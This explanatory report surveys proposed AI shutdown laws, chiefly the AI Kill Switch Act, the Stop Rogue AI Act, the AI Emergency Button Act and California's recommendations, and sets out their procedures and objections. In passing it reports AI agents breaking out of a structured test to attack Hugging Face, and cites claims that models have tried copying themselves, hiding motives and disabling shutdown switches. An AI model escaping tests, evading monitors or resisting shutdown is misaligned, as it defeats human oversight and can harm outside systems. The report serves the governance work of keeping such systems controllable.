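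NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. It also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and log what they do. Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, give it its own identity, require human approval at important points, and plan how to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

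Both efforts are voluntary, like the interim guidance from Britain's NCSC, but a customer or insurer can give them practical force by writing them into a contract.

### Bills in the US Congress

Congress had passed none of the federal bills below by late November 2026. Any still not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The table also includes a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and recommendations that his administration published in November 2026.

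| Measure | Who must be able to stop what | Who can order the stop | How it would be proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers: the training and use of their largest models | The developer, on conditions it has written down | Written safety protocol and yearly outside audit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies: their models and users' access to them | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company's confirmation, then a federal check |
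| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors: agents on their networks | The organisation itself | Through standards that NIST would write |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models: those models | The company | No test in the sponsor's summary |
| California's recommendations | Large developers: their models | State officials | A demonstration, with licensed auditors |

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

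The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include conduct that nobody intended and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if nobody is hurt.

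After an order, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (operating data), notifies users where possible, and confirms that it has complied.
2. The department checks this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the answer is no.
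4. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, within 60 days.

Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would operate the controls, not the government.

The verification step is stronger than anything in the EU Act, but it comes after the emergency. The bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't itself require a drill to show that it works. It also doesn't specify what the telemetry must contain. If the harness never recorded which processes the agents had started, inspectors couldn't tell whether anything was running, even if the company preserved all its telemetry.

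It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which its sponsors cited in support of it. An incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the test was still under way. Adding a sentence stating that effects on outside systems always count would remove this ambiguity.

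The Stop Rogue AI Act instead gives the task of overseeing an agent to the organisation whose network it runs on. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, the 9 September bill would have NIST write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time, and revoking their access at any moment. Agencies and federal contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The standards would be guidance for other companies.

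This bill addresses the employee's problem more directly than the Kill Switch Act does. If a federal order shut down the model behind the invoice agent, every other customer would lose it too, and the two queued payments would still go out on schedule. An inventory and a way to revoke one agent's access would help her more. The bill also calls for "provenance", meaning who made and runs an agent, so it wouldn't give her a record of which email led to a payment.

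Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is the simplest of the three. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to include a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. His objection did not defeat the bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the day before that Congress had no timetable for voting on this or two other AI bills.

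### California's second attempt

Under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, developers would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before they could begin training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself, and all modified versions that the developer controlled. The bill thus covered training explicitly, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Companies renting out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down the computing resources a customer was using to train or run such a model, providing a second switch in case the developer's failed.

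Newsom returned to the idea two years later in an executive order of 18 September 2026. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a possible emergency shutoff for the most advanced models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order itself did not require a kill switch.

The resulting report would let the state order shutdowns. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency, officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger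 had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power more narrowly, as a measure for when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. The difference matters in a fast incident because deciding to stop a system is often the slowest part of stopping it, and officials would take even longer if they first had to ask the company and wait for a refusal.

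California's plan has the strongest proof requirement of the American proposals, because developers would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting each company hire its own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

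All this needs legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Can any US authority order a running AI system to stop?

In *The Law of Stop* (4 October 2026), Perez claims that no US law made for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Congress has created no such power, he writes, and state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose. He surveyed 40 instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could run again.

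The government order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 doesn't contradict the claim, because it was an export-control measure, not a law made for AI. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, and an executive order on AI signed a week earlier had not provided a legal basis for it. That summer, OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request under a voluntary agreement.

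Later events haven't overturned the claim. California has no such power today, as the state's report confirms. On 19 November, three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Four days later, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that neither this proposal nor California's was law.

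However, the claim is true only of laws written for AI in general. Driverless cars also run on AI, and in October 2023 California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of the operator Cruise with immediate effect. It could do this because Cruise needed permits to put its cars on the road. Nobody needs a permit to run an AI agent, so officials have nothing comparable to suspend.

### Objections to the proposals

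One objection is that a shutdown would harm people who depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running if their AI provider has to stop. Paul made a similar point about Kennedy's bill in the Senate, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

The AI Kill Switch Act's high thresholds exclude most software makers, but not the businesses that use the covered models. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services to a backup or an earlier version. A backup helps only if it has been kept ready. A hospital that has never tested its prescription software with the earlier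 version may find out during the emergency that the two don't work together.

Copies of a model are harder to deal with. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that a capable model might resist a shutdown by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried all three. The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for an order, but the order goes to the company, which can't switch off a copy on someone else's server. Perez therefore proposes emergency powers over the infrastructure as well. SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have covered some of these copies, but not those on personal laptops.

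It is also unclear who should decide, and on what evidence. If both California and the federal government had the power, one could order a full shutdown while the other considered a restriction sufficient. Bureau of AI argues that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" leave officials to make the judgement under pressure. The list of incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act is more precise, but someone still has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether an AI system was pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. A good lineage record could help them decide, but none of these proposals specifically requires companies to keep one.

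Ted Lieu responds that the present situation is worse. In his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), he argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down such models. The June order supports his argument because it immediately affected every user of two models and had no published legal basis. Paul would rather have a bipartisan committee study the risks before Congress imposes any broad requirement. Kennedy rejected that proposal because another study could delay action further.
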